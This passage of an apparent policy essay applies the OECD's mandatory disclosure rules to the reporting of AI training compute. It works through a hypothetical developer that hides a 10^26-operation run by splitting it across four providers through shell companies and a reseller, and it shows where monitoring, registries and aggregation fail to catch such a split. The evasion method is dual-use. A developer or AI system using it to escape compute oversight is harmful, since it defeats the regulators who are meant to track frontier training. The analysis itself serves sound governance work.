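The same distinction should also apply to legal advice. Morrison Foerster recommends that data-centre operators consider whether to separate the compute they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, because the November 2026 rule adds linked sites together. Under the OECD's approach, a lawyer who explains how the count works would not be marketing avoidance, but a consultant who sells the separation as a way to serve the same customer without a licence would be.

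Resellers and data-centre brokers would often be the promoters, since they can design a plan and sell it. Company-formation agents, lawyers and engineers who adapt training software to run at several sites would be service providers. They would have to report if they could reasonably be expected to know what they were helping with. The OECD generally exempts banks that carry out routine transactions. Cloud companies should get no such exemption for very large orders, because an order for 7,500 chips isn't routine.

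The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, takes a milder approach. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might help a provider that already wants to report, but it would still let a provider legally stay silent to keep a $35 million order.

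A compulsory duty needs enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce it. Both reporting and evasion by customers rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### A reseller in Dublin

Suppose Ireland, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Britain and Germany have adopted these rules with the OECD's 30-day deadline. A reseller in Dublin offers to hide Lindau's run of 10^26 operations. A shell company in Cyprus would rent 7,500 chips from each of four providers for 96 days, and Lindau would have a secret option to buy the finished model for one euro.

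| Who | What happens in 2027 | Deadline | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller, Dublin | Agrees the finished plan with Lindau on 11 January | 10 February | Lindau, the plan and the other helpers it knows of |
| Formation agent, Cyprus | Forms the shell company on 18 January, knowing only its director | None | No report |
| Lawyer, Luxembourg | Drafts the option on 25 January | 24 February | Nothing that professional secrecy protects; Lindau gets a written notice |
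| Broker, London | Places the four orders on 1 February | 3 March | The shell company, the four providers and the total compute |
| Four providers | Start the run on 1 March | 31 March, if they should know about the plan | Probably no report, because each sees only a quarter |
| Lindau, Munich | Takes the first step on 18 January, when the agent forms the company | 17 February | Whatever the lawyer had to withhold |

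The plan matches hallmarks (a), (b) and (e). The reseller's report would reveal the whole plan, but the reseller also has the most to lose by filing it. A 5 per cent fee on the $139 million would earn it about $7 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty for not reporting would have to be at least $35 million to remove the expected profit.

The London broker is more likely to report honestly. It has never heard of Lindau, but it can see one customer placing four matching orders that together reach the threshold. Its report would lead the British authorities to the shell company, and the Cypriot agent could then tell investigators who the director is. Investigators would still have to trace the connection from the director to Munich. If the reseller used four brokers and four shell companies, none of the brokers would see the total either.

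### Thirty days is too long

The broker's report is due two days after the run starts. If Britain then exchanged disclosures once a year, on the same timetable as CRS data, Germany might not receive this one until the end of September 2028, almost 16 months after the run ended on 4 June 2027. With 100,000 chips instead of 30,000, the same run takes 29 days, so an engineer who started work for Lindau on the first day could meet the 30-day deadline and still report after the model was finished.

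Delay matters less for tax than for computing use. A tax authority that learns of an account late can often still collect the tax with interest, but a government can't recall a model once people have copied it. A provider can cut off the customer only if the warning arrives during the run.

A compute rule should therefore require disclosure before the computing starts, and the authority should forward the disclosure within days. This is feasible because good chips are scarce and developers must book thousands of them in advance. Egan and Heim also suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If Lindau used a single provider, these would come on about day 48 and day 77. If it split the work among four providers, its use at each would reach only 25 per cent of the threshold, and no provider would get a warning.

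### Few schemes and few independent advisers

The OECD's rules are designed partly to catch promoters who sell the same scheme to many clients. Very few developers can spend over $100 million on a training run, and they have their own lawyers and engineers. Most avoidance plans would be designed for a single developer, perhaps without any outside adviser, so the marketing test would catch little. It would catch more if governments adopted a threshold as low as 16 H100s, because thousands of customers might then want to avoid the threshold and someone would probably sell them a scheme for doing so.

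The OECD depends on regulated firms to report, but a chip reseller, unlike a bank or a law firm, may have no professional licence to lose. The Tax Justice Network's complaint about relying on good faith therefore applies even more strongly to computing use.

Employees may be a better source of information. A person can hide a bank account with one or two helpers, but a large training run needs a team, and many of its members would know where the model was going. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for employees who report violations. An engineer at Lindau could tell the German authorities more than the broker could, and the reward would help if the engineer lost their job.

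### Adding up compute and tracking chips

The surest way to detect Lindau's split is to combine the four providers' records. Egan and Heim suggest two ways to address the competition law problem. US antitrust authorities have already accepted that companies may share information about cyberattacks, and Congress could similarly protect this sharing. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. But if Lindau used four shell companies, the providers would find no common name and would have to compare the people who ultimately control their customers. Aggregation therefore depends on the attribution test.

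Alternatively, each provider could report every customer above 10^25 operations to one government office, which would add up each customer's use. Lindau would then need at least 11 providers to avoid being reported. The office would also get many false alarms. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training run takes, because of experiments and failed attempts. If the office flagged every developer whose total reached 10^26, it could flag one whose final run took only a quarter of that.

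*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip registry in which every advanced chip has a unique identity, and producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. This could reveal a data centre that no government knew about, but it would not expose Lindau, because all 30,000 chips would be where the registry listed them. The paper also proposes that states share some aggregated information about data centres and cloud jobs, but a national total could easily hide a single customer.

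To find Lindau, a registry would have to record what the chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple version in which data centres log the type, project and size of each job. It concludes that these logs give no strong guarantee, because an operator could probably falsify the entries and a user could make one job look like several. Inspectors could check more reliably by repeating parts of the work, but they would need the developer's code and data.

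*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter identity checks. Providers would log all access under verified names and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified, and regulators would inspect the logs. This would stop some anonymous shell companies, but a nominee with a genuine passport would pass. It would also create a detailed record of what every AI company was doing, which competitors and foreign spies would want to see.

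Egan and Heim expect strong industry resistance to anything that exposes proprietary data, and they worry that strict American rules would push customers who value privacy to providers elsewhere. They would therefore rely on billing and cluster data. The banking precedent on cost is discouraging. They cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to be much less burdensome because it would affect few customers and mostly large providers. That is plausible if the threshold is 10^26 operations, but much less so if it is 16 chips.

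### When a government is behind the user

The CRS assumes that the customer's home country wants the report, as France does. If a government secretly pays for a training run, reporting the run to that government only alerts it that somebody has noticed. The report would have to go to other countries instead, and the user's own government could forbid local advisers to file it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers customer checks unlikely to apply to verification between states. One obvious reason is that a government can order a data centre under its control to lie.

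Countries that supply chips have some leverage over providers abroad. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, one condition for certain chip exports to China is that the recipient rigorously checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An exporting country can respond to sham checks by refusing further sales, but only if it discovers them, and the threat of refusal does nothing about chips that have already arrived or that the importing country makes itself.

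For a regulator, the main advantage of compute over bank accounts is that it can be physically inspected. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which contained AI chips in 2023. With their cooling, Lindau's 30,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from an electricity company. If the run were split between four sites, each would draw about 10 megawatts. An inspector at one site could count the 7,500 chips there, but would need records from the other three to learn the size of the run.
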